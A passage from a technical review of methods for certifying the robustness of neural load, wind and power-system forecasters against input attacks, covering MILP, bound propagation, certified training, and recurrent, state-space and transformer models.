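The constraints force h = z when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. The weighted sums and the per-entry radius are also linear, so the whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A solver finds the maximum and minimum forecast over this program. In the example, only h₂ needs a yes-or-no variable. The forecast covers [0.3, 0.5] when b = 0 and is always 0.5 when b = 1, so its true range is [0.3, 0.5].

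The solver's answer is a proof only if the interval [l, u] contains every value that z can take within the perturbation set. Suppose an engineer sets u = 0.1 for h₂, perhaps because z never exceeded 0.1 in the training data. The constraints then rule out every input with s above 1.1, and the solver returns a maximum of 0.1 for h₂ without warning, although the true maximum is 0.2. Limits that are much too wide keep the proof valid but slow the solver down.

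Xu and Teng point out both problems and use interval propagation, which always gives valid bounds when done correctly. However, their printed formula also replaces negative network inputs with zero before the first layer. This is correct for ReLU outputs but not for the sine and cosine values that encode the calendar, many of which are negative. Unless their code treats the first layer differently, some of their bounds could exclude the true worst case.

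A solver that stops early also leaves a gap between the worst case it has found and the bound it has proved, and the certificate is the proved bound.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the speed of linear relaxation with the exactness of case-splitting. Suppose an operator wants a proof that the example forecast never exceeds 0.55. Linear relaxation with α = 0 gives only 0.7, so the verifier splits the problem on h₂:

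- If h₂ is on, the forecast is (s − 0.5) − (s − 1) = 0.5.
- If h₂ is off, the forecast is s − 0.5 and s is at most 1.

In the second case, a bound over the whole input range would ignore the condition on s and still give 0.7. β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound extension of CROWN, builds the condition into the bound. Since 1 − s is never negative in this case, adding β(1 − s) with β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid:

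$$f\;\le\;(s-0.5)+\beta\,(1-s)$$

With β = 1 this equals 0.5. Both cases are now below 0.55, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting uncertain units until it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the limit, or run out of time. The number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of uncertain units, but good bounds settle most cases early.

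The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, checks whether a given limit holds, but an operator usually wants the smallest limit that does. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) search for it by bisection. If the tool proves a limit, they try a lower one, and if it finds a counterexample or times out, they try a higher one. Six checks narrow a range of 0 to 1,600 MW to 25 MW. A timeout can make the final limit higher than necessary but not invalid.

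### Certifying daily energy and ramps

A ramp or a daily total is a weighted sum of the hourly forecasts, so the engineer can add it to the network as one more linear layer. Suppose the example network also forecasts a second hour, f₂ = h₁, with a true range of [0.3, 0.7]. The ramp is

$$f_2-f_1=h_1-(h_1-h_2)=h_2$$

which lies in [0, 0.2], a rise of at most 200 MW. Subtracting the exact hourly ranges gives [−0.2, 0.4] instead, because the calculation combines the lowest value of one hour with the highest value of the other.

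For interval propagation, the engineer should multiply the new layer's weights into the network's last layer before computing any limits. The h₁ terms then cancel, and intervals give exactly [0, 0.2]. If the new layer stays separate, intervals give [−0.4, 0.6], which is wider than the result of subtracting the exact ranges. Linear relaxation does the multiplication automatically as it works backwards.

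The two-hour energy is 2h₁ − h₂, with a true range of [0.6, 1.2]. Adding the hourly ranges gives the same result, because raising the readings never lowers the forecast for either hour. Certifying the total energy directly gives a tighter range only when an attack that raises the forecast for some hours has to lower it for others.

A 24-hour forecaster with outputs for every hour, the daily total and all 21 three-hour ramps has 46 outputs, and each needs an upper and a lower limit. These 92 limits are deterministic, so they all hold at once without the adjustment that smoothing's probabilistic limits need. The daily peak is a nonlinear function of the hourly outputs, but 23 more ReLU units can compute it by applying max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b) repeatedly.

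### Convolutions and weather maps

A convolution is a linear layer in which many units share the same few weights, so every formula above still applies. Interval propagation applies each filter to the midpoints and the absolute values of its weights to the half-widths. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output in networks such as ResNets, create another dependency problem, because interval propagation bounds the two parts as if they were unrelated, while linear relaxation preserves the dependence between them.

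Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, verified convolutional networks that read 30 time steps of sensor data. Their method represents the possible values in each layer by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on the movement along them, which preserves links between units much as linear relaxation does. One network estimated a battery's charge from five features, and the property to prove was that the estimate stays within 5 percentage points of the true charge. The table shows the average time per input window:

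| Inputs the noise can change | Number of inputs | Time at 1% noise | Windows proved at 1% | Windows proved at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, last time step | 1 | 0.7 s | 100% | 100% |
| One feature, all time steps | 30 | 20.9 s | 100% | 100% |
| All features, last time step | 5 | 0.8 s | 100% | 0% |
| All features, all time steps | 150 | 36.2 s | 100% | 0% |

Verification time depended mainly on how many inputs could change, while the share of cases proved depended on which features could change. Noise in the last time step caused almost all the damage. This matches the finding that the latest readings matter most in load forecasters and pretrained models.

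A second network estimated the remaining life of a jet engine from 17 features. Only 13% of its windows passed, and that share stayed the same as noise on one feature's last reading increased. The network was inaccurate, so most estimates fell outside the allowed band around the true value even without noise. A proof about error can fail because of poor clean accuracy, even when noise barely changes the forecast. Verification took too long when all 510 inputs could change, so Pal and colleagues left out that case.

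Forecasters that take weather maps as input are far larger than load networks like Xu and Teng's, which has 70 ReLU units and six inputs that an attacker can reach. The German wind model of Heinrich and colleagues takes 42,500 wind speeds per forecast hour. On a map of 100 × 85 cells, the first layer of a standard ResNet-34 alone would have about 137,600 units, which is too many yes-or-no variables for exact verification. Interval propagation would run easily, but its errors multiply from layer to layer. If it overstated the spread by half at each of 34 layers, the final interval would be almost a million times too wide.

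Describing the attack with fewer numbers would make verification easier. For instance, an engineer could assume that the attacker shifts the wind by up to 0.5 m/s in each of 20 regions for each of the five hours of maps. A linear layer in front of the network would turn those 100 numbers into full maps, but the certificate would not cover attacks that vary within a region.

### Certified training

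Networks that engineers train in the ordinary way usually have loose bounds. Certified training fixes this by minimising a proved upper limit on the worst-case error. For regression the limit is simple. If the forecast must lie in [l, u], the squared error against the true value y is largest at one of the two ends:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\big(f(x')-y\big)^2\;\le\;\max\big((l-y)^2,\;(u-y)^2\big)$$

Training usually mixes this with the clean loss:

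$$(1-\kappa)\,\big(f(x)-y\big)^2+\kappa\,\max\big((l-y)^2,\;(u-y)^2\big)$$

The radius and κ both start at zero, which gives the ordinary loss, and grow during training. For a 24-hour window, the engineer sums this loss over the hours and can add terms for ramps or the daily total.

In the two-unit example with a true load of 0.45, the interval [0.1, 0.7] gives a worst-case loss of 0.35² ≈ 0.12. The single-unit version of the same forecaster has the interval [0.3, 0.5] and a worst-case loss of 0.15² ≈ 0.02. The two versions make identical forecasts, but certified training favours the single-unit version because its bounds are tighter. This may help explain why, as *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports, training on intervals has given the best results in practice even though they are the loosest bounds. The same paper finds that intervals fail to certify networks trained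 in the ordinary way.

The gradual start matters because intervals in an untrained network can be very wide. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) found that when the radius changes quickly, the intervals in the hidden layers do not settle and training becomes unstable. Adding a penalty on the width of those intervals fixed this. Interval training takes roughly three times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with eight times for training with a seven-step PGD attack. The code for *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) is part of CTRAIN, an open-source library for certified training.

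Certified training can also make later verification faster. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, used proved bounds to train controllers for a simulated drone and split the hardest regions of the input space during training. Final verification took 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for an earlier method that trained on individual counterexamples, and the proof covered a much larger region.

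### What certified training costs in accuracy

The closest published parallel to a small load forecaster comes from car engines. Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units to estimate how much fuel an engine had injected. Its inputs were a time series from one sensor and a single reading from another. The perturbation set allowed changes of 1% in each value of the time series and 0.1% in the other reading, based on measured sensor noise. Their cheap bound comes from a linear relaxation, and a MILP solver computed the exact worst case. The table gives the mean relative error on 1,000 test samples:

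| Training | Clean | PGD attack | Exact worst case | Cheap bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.61% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| With random noise | 6.79% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Certified | 10.78% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Certified for large quantities only | 6.53% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Certified training cut the exact worst-case error by almost two thirds but raised the clean error by 63%. By the break-even formula used earlier for the wind models, it lowers the average error only if an attacker alters more than about 13% of the inputs. It also tightened the faster bound from 4.5 to 0.3 percentage points above the exact worst case. An operator with such a network could skip the exact method, which took 15 to 20 minutes for the 1,000 samples.

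The last row shows a compromise that gives up less clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues trained with the clean loss on all the data and added the certified loss only for samples with large fuel quantities, where accuracy matters most. For normalised quantities between 0.6 and 1.0, the guaranteed worst-case error was 10.69%, compared with 17.78% after ordinary training, while the clean error rose only from 2.7% to 3%. A utility could do the same for load by applying the certified loss only to peak hours, if it accepted weaker guarantees overnight.

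### Verified networks elsewhere in power systems

Power engineers have verified several kinds of neural network that don't forecast. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis built what they describe as the first verification framework for power systems. Their networks classify an operating point as safe or unsafe by either small-signal stability (whether the grid settles after a small disturbance) or N−1 security (whether it can lose any one component). They used MILP on test grids of up to 162 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect. To keep the problem solvable, they tightened the bounds on each layer and removed many of the weights. On a 9-bus grid, retraining with the counterexamples they found improved both accuracy and robustness. They also note that a changed classification isn't always a mistake, since a small change can make a point near the real safety boundary unsafe.

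Su and Zhao verified a five-layer network that predicts whether a 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid would stay stable after a large fault. For 1,000 random operating points, they allowed generation and load to vary by up to 5% and ran the methods from cheapest to most expensive:

| Outcome | Share of points |
|---|---|
| PGD found an input that changed the prediction | 63.4% |
| α-CROWN proved that no such input exists | 29.7% |
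| β-CROWN proved it by splitting units | 6.5% |
| No answer | 0.4% |

The average time was 0.2 seconds per point. Su and Zhao then used the verifier to choose a safer generation schedule, which cost $19,057.80 instead of $19,035.60, an increase of 0.1%. Their proofs cover the network's prediction, and the network misclassifies a little under 1% of cases.

Giraud and colleagues tackled a harder problem, AC optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generation that meets demand within the grid's physical limits. Their networks take demand at every load and predict the solution. The perturbation set was very large, because each load could be anywhere from 60% to 100% of its nominal value. They added CROWN's bounds on constraint violations to the training loss, then used α,β-CROWN to prove the final limits. The table shows results for a network that predicts all the voltages on a 793-bus grid.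 The figures are multiples of a reference value, and a normal voltage is close to 1:

| Worst violation | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, training with bounds | Largest in 5,000 test samples, training with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Generators' active power | 3,820 | 4.66 | 0.76 |
| Generators' reactive power | 3,559 | 6.72 | 0.54 |

The limits for the ordinary network are uninformative, since no grid could run at 53 times its normal voltage. Training with bounds tightened the limits by a factor of about 150 or more. The proved limits are still six to twelve times the worst violations in the test data, and the true worst case lies somewhere between the two. Giraud and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their time limit for each proof.

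The loss of accuracy was uneven. Across four grids, the cost of the predicted solution ranged from 2 percentage points further from the optimum to 1.4 points closer to it. But on the 793-bus grid, the network's match to demand at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Training took 42% longer. A simpler network that predicts only the generators' settings lost no accuracy and took no longer to train, but it can't be used to certify line flows.

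Whether a proof is possible often depends on the radius, meaning how far the inputs are allowed to change. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) tested a network that calculates power flows on a 24-bus grid. It proved 54.5% of cases when inputs could change by 2% of their normalised range, 2.2% at a radius of 5% and none at 10%. Verification time rose from 5 seconds at a radius of 1% to 73 seconds at 10%.

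Interval propagation can handle much larger systems when the calculation has few layers. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* applied it directly to the equations of a dispatch problem, without a neural network. Its bounds were within 3.98% of the optimum on average for small grids, and the method scaled to a grid of 8,316 buses with thousands of possible outages.

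### Load, wind and solar forecasters

No published load, wind or solar forecaster appears to have a certificate from bound propagation or certified training. The closest result is Xu and Teng's exact attack search, which can also serve as a certificate. If the solver finishes and the layer bounds are valid, the highest and lowest forecasts it finds are the tightest possible bounds on the forecast. On their small load network, finding the worst set of weather inputs to block took 3.16 milliseconds per sample with parallel processing.

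The exact search also covered falsified weather values. When each value could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, falsification raised the forecast about as much as blocking inputs did. At larger radii, falsification raised it much more. Blocking all the weather inputs lowered the forecast more than falsification did at every radius tested.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the test error of a regression model on household electricity consumption data when an attacker has altered some of the training data but not the forecast inputs. For deeper models, bounds based on CROWN were tighter than interval bounds. The bounds loosened as training went on, and did so faster at a higher learning rate.

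A utility could already use this method to certify a small feedforward load forecaster. Su and Zhao's α-CROWN and β-CROWN checks took about half a second on average. If a load forecaster of similar size needed the same time, checking 92 chosen limits on its hours, ramps and daily total would take 46 seconds, short enough to repeat for every day-ahead forecast. A binary search for the tightest limits, with six checks per limit, would take under five minutes. It is harder to determine whether the limits would be narrow enough to use at a realistic radius such as 1 °C, which would require a test on real load data.

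## Guarantees for recurrent, state-space and transformer forecasters

A feedforward forecaster passes its inputs through a fixed number of layers. A recurrent forecaster applies the same layer once for every hour of history, so a verifier has to carry its bounds through that layer 24, 96 or 168 times, which makes them wider. Transformers don't loop over time, but their attention layers multiply one uncertain quantity by another, which also widens the bounds.

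### Why bounds widen with time

The simplest recurrent model keeps one number in memory and updates it with each new reading:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

Consider a model that multiplies its memory by a at each step and adds the new reading. If an attacker can change every reading by up to ε, the memory after n steps can shift by up to ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). Over 24 steps this is 9.2ε for a = 0.9 and 44.5ε for a = 1.05. With a = 0.9 the shift never exceeds 10ε, however long the history, but with a = 1.05 it is over 2,000ε after 96 steps. These are exact worst cases, so only a different model can reduce them, not a better proof method.

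Loose proof methods add to this growth. Suppose a forecaster tracks the daily cycle with a pair of numbers. Every hour, it rotates the pair by 15°, multiplies both numbers by 0.9, and adds to each a reading with an error of up to ε. After 24 steps, neither number can shift by more than 11.5ε. Interval propagation gives a bound of 91ε because it treats the errors in the two numbers as independent at every step. Linear relaxation (CROWN) accounts for their dependence and gives 11.5ε.

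Nonlinear units are harder to verify because the verifier has to enclose each one between two lines at every time step. Lin and Hong (2026) explain in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* that the slack in these bounds at an early step feeds back into the network's memory and builds up over all later steps.

An engineer can avoid relaxation by unrolling the loop into one long feedforward network and solving it exactly, but size is an obstacle. A layer of 64 ReLU units that reads 168 hours becomes a network of 10,752 units. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) instead encodes the recurrence directly as a mixed-integer program, using bound propagation through time to fix some of the binary variables in advance. This method was up to ten times faster than earlier ones on simulated control tasks, but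 it needs piecewise-linear networks, so an LSTM would first need a piecewise-linear approximation.

### Planes for LSTM gates

An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its own previous output:

$$c_t=\mathrm{sig}(u_t)\,c_{t-1}+\mathrm{sig}(v_t)\tanh(w_t),\qquad h_t=\mathrm{sig}(o_t)\tanh(c_t)$$

Here c is the memory, h is the output, sig is the S-shaped sigmoid function, and u, v, w and o are weighted sums. An attack on the inputs changes both factors of each product, and a product of two uncertain numbers isn't linear in them.

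A verifier can still enclose a product between flat planes. If a gate g lies between g_L and g_U, and the memory c between c_L and c_U, then two planes lie above the product:

$$g\,c\;\le\;c_U\,g+g_L\,c-g_L c_U,\qquad g\,c\;\le\;c_L\,g+g_U\,c-g_U c_L$$

Two similar planes lie below it. The error of the left-hand plane is (c_U − c)(g − g_L), which is at most the width of one range times the width of the other. Halving the attack radius roughly halves both widths, which cuts this maximum error by about three quarters.

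Suppose the memory c is between 400 and 500 MW and the gate g is between 0.6 and 0.8. The forecast is c for one hour and g·c for the next, a ramp of g·c − c. The true fall is between 80 and 200 MW. Interval bounds give a fall of 0 to 260 MW because they bound the two hours separately. The left-hand upper plane gives a smallest possible fall of 60 MW, and the right-hand one gives the exact value, 80 MW.

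Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) describe *POPQORN* as the first verifier with guarantees for recurrent networks. It bounds each whole product, such as sig(u)·c, between two planes and carries the planes back from the output to the inputs, which gives closed-form lower and upper limits on each output. Finding the planes by gradient descent is slow. On a server with 16 graphics cards, certifying 1,000 images took about four hours for LSTMs that read each image in 4 steps and a day for those that read it in 14. The certified radius generally shrank as the number of steps grew.

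Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find the planes faster in their verifier, Prover:

1. Sample 100 points from the rectangle of possible values and fit the closest plane that stays below the product at all of them, which is a small linear program.
2. Calculate the largest amount by which the plane rises above the product anywhere in the rectangle, and lower the plane by that amount. This makes the bound valid.
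3. Repeat with samples from four triangles within the rectangle, to get five candidate planes.
4. Mix the five by gradient descent to tighten the limit on the final output.

The last step matters because the closest plane for each product doesn't always give the best final bound. In the paper's example of a single LSTM cell, the verifier had to prove that one output always exceeds another. The closest planes showed only that the difference was at least −0.11, which was not enough to prove this, while the mixed planes showed that it was at least 0.01.

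Prover handled a two-layer LSTM with 32 units per layer that recognises spoken digits from about 15 frames of sound. Mixing the planes doubled the number of certified recordings in one setting. The attacker could change each sound sample by 0.003% to 0.03% of the loudest one, which would be 0.3 to 3 MW on a grid with a 10,000 MW peak. But a recording has roughly 3,000 samples, far more than the number of inputs to a load forecaster. Ryou and colleagues also verified a four-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer that classifies motion-sensor data.

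Lin and Hong start from POPQORN's bounds and split the range of a hidden unit when those bounds are too loose. They rank units by estimated influence on the output and split early time steps first, since a tighter bound there also tightens the bounds at every later step. For sigmoid and tanh units, they choose the split point that minimizes the area between the enclosing lines.

They tested the method on small LSTMs with 4 to 32 units that read handwritten digits. For each of 50 images per network, they raised the radius until POPQORN's bounds first failed, then tried splitting. The table adds up the results for four network sizes:

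| Time steps | Images where the basic bounds failed | Recovered by splitting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 70 | 55% |
| 2 | 176 | 112 | 64% |
| 4 | 200 | 89 | 45% |
| 7 | 200 | 42 | 21% |

A recovered image may mean only a small gain, since the radius rose in steps of 0.001. Simple recurrent networks without gates showed the same decline. With 16 tanh units, splitting recovered 35 of 50 images at 8 time steps and 16 of 50 at 32. Lin and Hong class another verifier, Cert-RNN, with methods that rely on interval-style bounds, which have the weakness over long sequences shown in the rotating example above.

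Load forecasters typically read 96 to 240 hours of history, far longer than the sequences in most of these tests. An engineer could feed in a whole day of readings at each step, so that a week takes seven steps. The single-farm wind LSTMs discussed earlier, which use 12 hours of history to forecast 8 hours, are close to the verified lengths.

### Numerical outputs and forecasts fed back as inputs

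All these recurrent verifiers target classifiers. Ko and colleagues limited their study to classifiers because mistakes are hard to define in other tasks. Their bounds on each output carry over directly to a forecaster, where the certificate for an hour is the larger of the distances from the clean forecast to its upper and lower bounds.

A classifier can be certified with loose bounds as long as the correct label stays ahead, but every megawatt of slack widens a forecaster's certificate. Verifiers for classifiers search for the largest radius that keeps the label, whereas in forecasting the operator has already fixed the radius and needs one calculation per limit. Refinement then has to tighten the upper and lower limits of each hour separately, which takes 48 optimisations for a 24-hour window. Splitting a unit helps less often than in classification, because the upper limit after a split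 is the higher of the two branches' limits.

Autoregressive forecasters, described earlier, feed each forecast back in as an input, which can widen the bounds further. Suppose a decoder, the part of the network that produces the forecasts, follows

$$z_{t+1}=1.2\,z_t-0.3\,\hat y_t,\qquad \hat y_t=z_t$$

The forecast equals the memory, so the memory is multiplied by 0.9 each hour. If an attack shifts the first hour's forecast by 100 MW, it shifts the 24th by only 9 MW. A verifier that stores separate ranges for the memory and the fed-back forecast multiplies the width by 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 each hour, so the range is more than a million megawatts wide by hour 24. Linear relaxation recovers the factor of 0.9 by tracing the forecast back to the memory.

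With a nonlinear decoder, some looseness in the bound on each forecast still carries into the bound on the next. A decoder that returns all 24 hours in one pass avoids this because it doesn't feed forecasts back in. Forecasters such as DeepAR feed back random samples, which can be arbitrarily large, so a deterministic bound has to hold the random numbers fixed.

Hosseini and colleagues study a similar loop, in which a network's actions change what it observes next. They prove that verifying a fixed number of steps is decidable for piecewise-linear systems, but verifying all future time is undecidable in general. Forecast windows have a fixed length, so a ReLU forecaster can in principle be verified exactly, although the computation may take too long.

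### State-space forecasters and the Spacetime model

State-space models carry a memory forward by matrix multiplication, which makes its growth over time easier to analyse. Anand and Pappas used this property to study Spacetime, a forecaster whose encoder reads the history and whose decoder produces the forecast.

Each encoder layer updates several small memories with fixed matrices, then mixes them with a feedforward network that uses GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The decoder is linear and also predicts its own next inputs, so it can forecast as many hours ahead as the operator wants. Anand and Pappas prove that the decoder alone can represent the Kalman predictor, the best linear one-step forecaster for data that depends on its own past plus random noise.

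If the model has one layer in each part and its feedforward networks change nothing, the whole forecaster is a single matrix H applied to the history u. For forecast hour i, counted from zero, and a reading n hours older than the latest one, the entry is

$$H_{i,n}=R\,(P+QF)^i\,\sum_{m=0}^{n}P^{\,n-m}\,Q\,C\,A^{m}B$$

The encoder has the matrices A, B and C, and the decoder has P, Q and R. The matrix F predicts the decoder's next input. An attack of Euclidean length r then shifts the whole forecast window by at most

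$$\|\hat y'-\hat y\|_2\;\le\;r\,\sigma_{\max}(H)$$

where σ_max(H) is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. The bound is exact, since some attack reaches it. For an attacker who can change each reading by ε, the earlier rule for linear models gives an exact limit for every hour, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values in that row of H.

The powers in the formula show where errors grow:

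- **History.** If A or P is unstable, meaning that repeated multiplication makes some vector grow, errors in old readings grow too. With a factor of 1.05 per hour, the oldest of 84 readings has 57 times its original weight by the end of the history.
- **Forecast window.** If P + QF is unstable, errors grow with each hour ahead. At 1.05 per hour they triple over a day and grow more than 3,000-fold over a week.
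- **State size.** Anand and Pappas also derive a limit that grows with the square root of the number of values in the decoder's memory.

The experiments only partly support these points. On a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose with both the history length and the forecast window. But the tests of longer histories used stable encoders, with growth factors of 0.87 to 0.93, so they don't show the effect of an unstable one. Tripling the decoder's memory from 2 values to 6 raised the error by less than 2%, from 4.04 to 4.11, while the square-root limit would allow a rise of 73%.

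The formula doesn't certify the full Spacetime model, whose GeLU networks are active, but it suggests that the model would be easier to certify than an LSTM. Because the matrices are fixed, a verifier can treat the whole recursion over 84 hours as one linear layer and relax only the GeLU units. The number of relaxed layers then depends on the network's depth, not the length of the history. Mamba lacks this advantage because its update depends on the input, so the verifier must again handle products of uncertain quantities. Anand and Pappas cite a study that found errors may explode in such models.

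### Attackers limited by a detector

In Anand and Pappas's study, the attacker knows the model, the training data and the alarm threshold, and has to avoid setting off the operator's alarm. The alarm can compare each incoming reading with the average of the model's earlier forecasts for that hour, or it can use an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce normal data and reproduces unusual data poorly.

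This limit allows some attacks that a fixed radius rules out. An input pattern can grow at every step while a linear encoder's output stays near zero. In one small trained model, the pattern grew by a factor of 1.39 per step, roughly doubling every two hours. A plain range check on the readings would eventually catch it.

The adversarial training described earlier used data from one of 321 electricity customers, with 84 hours of history and forecasts for the next 12. The ordinary model's MAPE was 6.53%. The table shows the mean absolute error after fine-tuning against each kind of attack, with results under attack averaged over 50 test windows:

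| Limit on the attack | Clean error (kW) | Size of the attack | Error under attack (kW) | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.18 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Autoencoder alarm | 46.36 | 634 | 224.86 | 0.35 |
| Alarm on forecast error | 46.20 | 236 | 107.87 | 0.46 |
| Fixed limit on the input | 46.35 | 397 | 153.91 | 0.39 |

The 10% gain that Anand and Pappas report is the difference between 0.35 and 0.39 in the last column. Both values come from fine-tuned models, and the table doesn't include the ordinary model's error under attack, so the result doesn't show how much fine-tuning helped on electricity data.

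An operator would probably care more about total error, and the autoencoder alarm did worse on that measure. The attacks it missed caused twice the error of those the other alarm missed. It also gave false alarms every month, compared with two to three a year for the other.

On river-flow data, fine-tuning lowered the error under attack from 12.06 to 10.10, but it lowered the error on unattacked data more, from 10.62 to 7.35. The attack therefore added more error after fine-tuning (2.75) than before (1.44).

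An attacker can also attack without access to the model. Because the forecaster behaves almost linearly, raising all readings by 5% raises the forecast by about 5%. Anand and Pappas scale the readings just enough to keep the forecast error below the level that triggers an alarm. Against the ordinary model, this caused 40% more error than PGD on river-flow data and almost four times as much on road-traffic data. They calculate the scaling from the true future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

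### Attention and softmax

An attention layer turns each time step, or each block of steps, into a vector called a token. From every token it computes a query, a key and a value. The layer's output for a query q is a weighted average of the values:

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},\qquad y=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Softmax turns the scores s into the weights a. An attack can change the query, keys and values together, so the layer multiplies uncertain numbers twice, once to compute the scores and once to compute the weighted average.

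Softmax is easier to bound than it looks. Its weights always add up to 1, so if every score can move by up to δ, the weighted average moves by at most tanh(δ/2) times the range of the values, however many tokens there are. A verifier that bounds each weight separately loses this property because it allows weights that don't add up to 1. Suppose a layer averages the loads of three past days (8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 MW), and each score lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Separate weight limits allow an average anywhere from 6,778 to 11,535 MW, far outside the range of the three loads. The true range of the average is 8,859 to 9,141 MW.

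Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) compute this true range quickly in *Vertex-Softmax*. The average is highest when the tokens with the largest values have their upper scores and the rest have their lower scores. For K tokens, the verifier therefore sorts the values and checks K + 1 cut-off points. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no method that uses only the score ranges can give a tighter range.

The queries and keys are harder to handle. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that finding the exact worst case of a single attention head is NP-hard when each input has its own range and the query can vary, even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be found in polynomial time. This could help forecasters whose queries come only from calendar inputs, such as the hour and weekday to predict, because an attacker can't change those. Ataei also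 solves the case where each token can take only a few listed values. This case resembles an attack that blocks readings, which the operator then replaces with known substitutes.

For the general case, Ataei treats the scores, weights and values in one optimisation problem, so the bound accounts for the links between them. The bound's looseness shrinks with the square of the radius. On the attention heads of GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, the bound was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than the one from linear bound propagation. However, it covers only one head at a time, not the whole network.

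Another approach limits the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a layer's output to the change in its input. Standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, if one token has key and value M and another has key and value −M, the output for a query q is M·tanh(qM). Its slope at q = 0 is M², which grows without limit as the tokens get larger. To bound the constant, an engineer can cap the size of the tokens or base the attention scores on distances instead of dot products.

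The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so the bound for the whole network is usually very loose. A transformer layer adds the output of its attention block, and then of its feedforward block, to the signal passing through. If both blocks have a constant of 1, each addition can double a change in the signal, and six layers can multiply it by up to 4,096. With constants of 0.1, the factor is at most about 3, but blocks that weak may limit the network's accuracy.

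### Verified sizes and the effect of patches

The largest complete transformers with published bounds classify text. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tested networks with one to six layers and 512 hidden units, and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Two planes bound each product from above and two from below. An earlier verifier always used the same plane on each side, while their method, BuFFeT, mixes the two planes on each side with a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

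BuFFeT's gain over the earlier verifier grew with depth. It certified about the same radius with one layer and up to 3.6 times the radius with six. The attacker could change only one word per sentence, which for a forecaster would mean one time step. The networks also left out the division by the standard deviation that normal transformers include. Many transformer forecasters also divide by the standard deviation of the input window, and a verifier would have to relax that step too.

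Rezazadeh and Davoodi let the attacker change every pixel, but their networks were much smaller. One type had to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified when every pixel could change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Patches per image | Pixels per patch | Linear relaxation | With exact softmax range |
|---|---|---|---|
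| 16 | 49 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 49 | 16 | 46.5% | 92.5% |

PatchTST, one of the strongest load forecasters, groups consecutive hours into patches and turns each patch into one token. Longer patches produce fewer tokens, so a verifier has fewer attention products to relax. With 240 hours of history, each attention head computes 57,600 scores for hourly tokens and 100 for daily patches.

But a longer patch also gives the attacker more inputs to change at once. If every reading can move by ε, a daily patch of 24 hourly readings can move by a Euclidean distance of 4.9ε, and the bound on a product gets looser as the ranges of its factors widen. In the image tests, the networks with smaller patches were easier to certify despite having three times as many tokens. The networks may also have differed in other ways, so an engineer would need to try several patch lengths on load data.

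### When smoothing is the better choice

Randomized smoothing needs only the model's forecasts, so gates, feedback loops and attention don't affect its proof. In the rotating example above, it limits the shift to 15.8ε, which is 38% more than linear relaxation's exact 11.5ε but far less than the 91ε from interval bounds. Smoothing's bound doesn't loosen with each time step, although its protection per reading still falls as the history gets longer.

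The table matches each type of forecaster with the method that currently suits it best:

| Forecaster | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear state-space model | Exact formula | Covers no nonlinear layers |
| State-space model with fixed matrices | Linear relaxation | No published test on a forecaster |
| Small ReLU recurrent network | Mixed-integer programming or splitting | Time grows quickly with history |
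| LSTM with up to about 15 steps | Planes with refinement | Published tests cover classifiers only |
| LSTM with long history, or Mamba | Smoothing | Small radius per reading |
| Transformer with a few layers, where the attacker changes one token | Mixed planes | Wider attacks need much smaller networks |
| Large pretrained transformer | Smoothing | Thousands of forecasts per certificate |

A utility that can choose its model could avoid some of these limits at the design stage. A stable state-space forecaster with fixed matrices, or a small transformer with calendar-based queries, would give a verifier fewer uncertain products to bound than an LSTM of similar size.

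## How to test a claim of robustness

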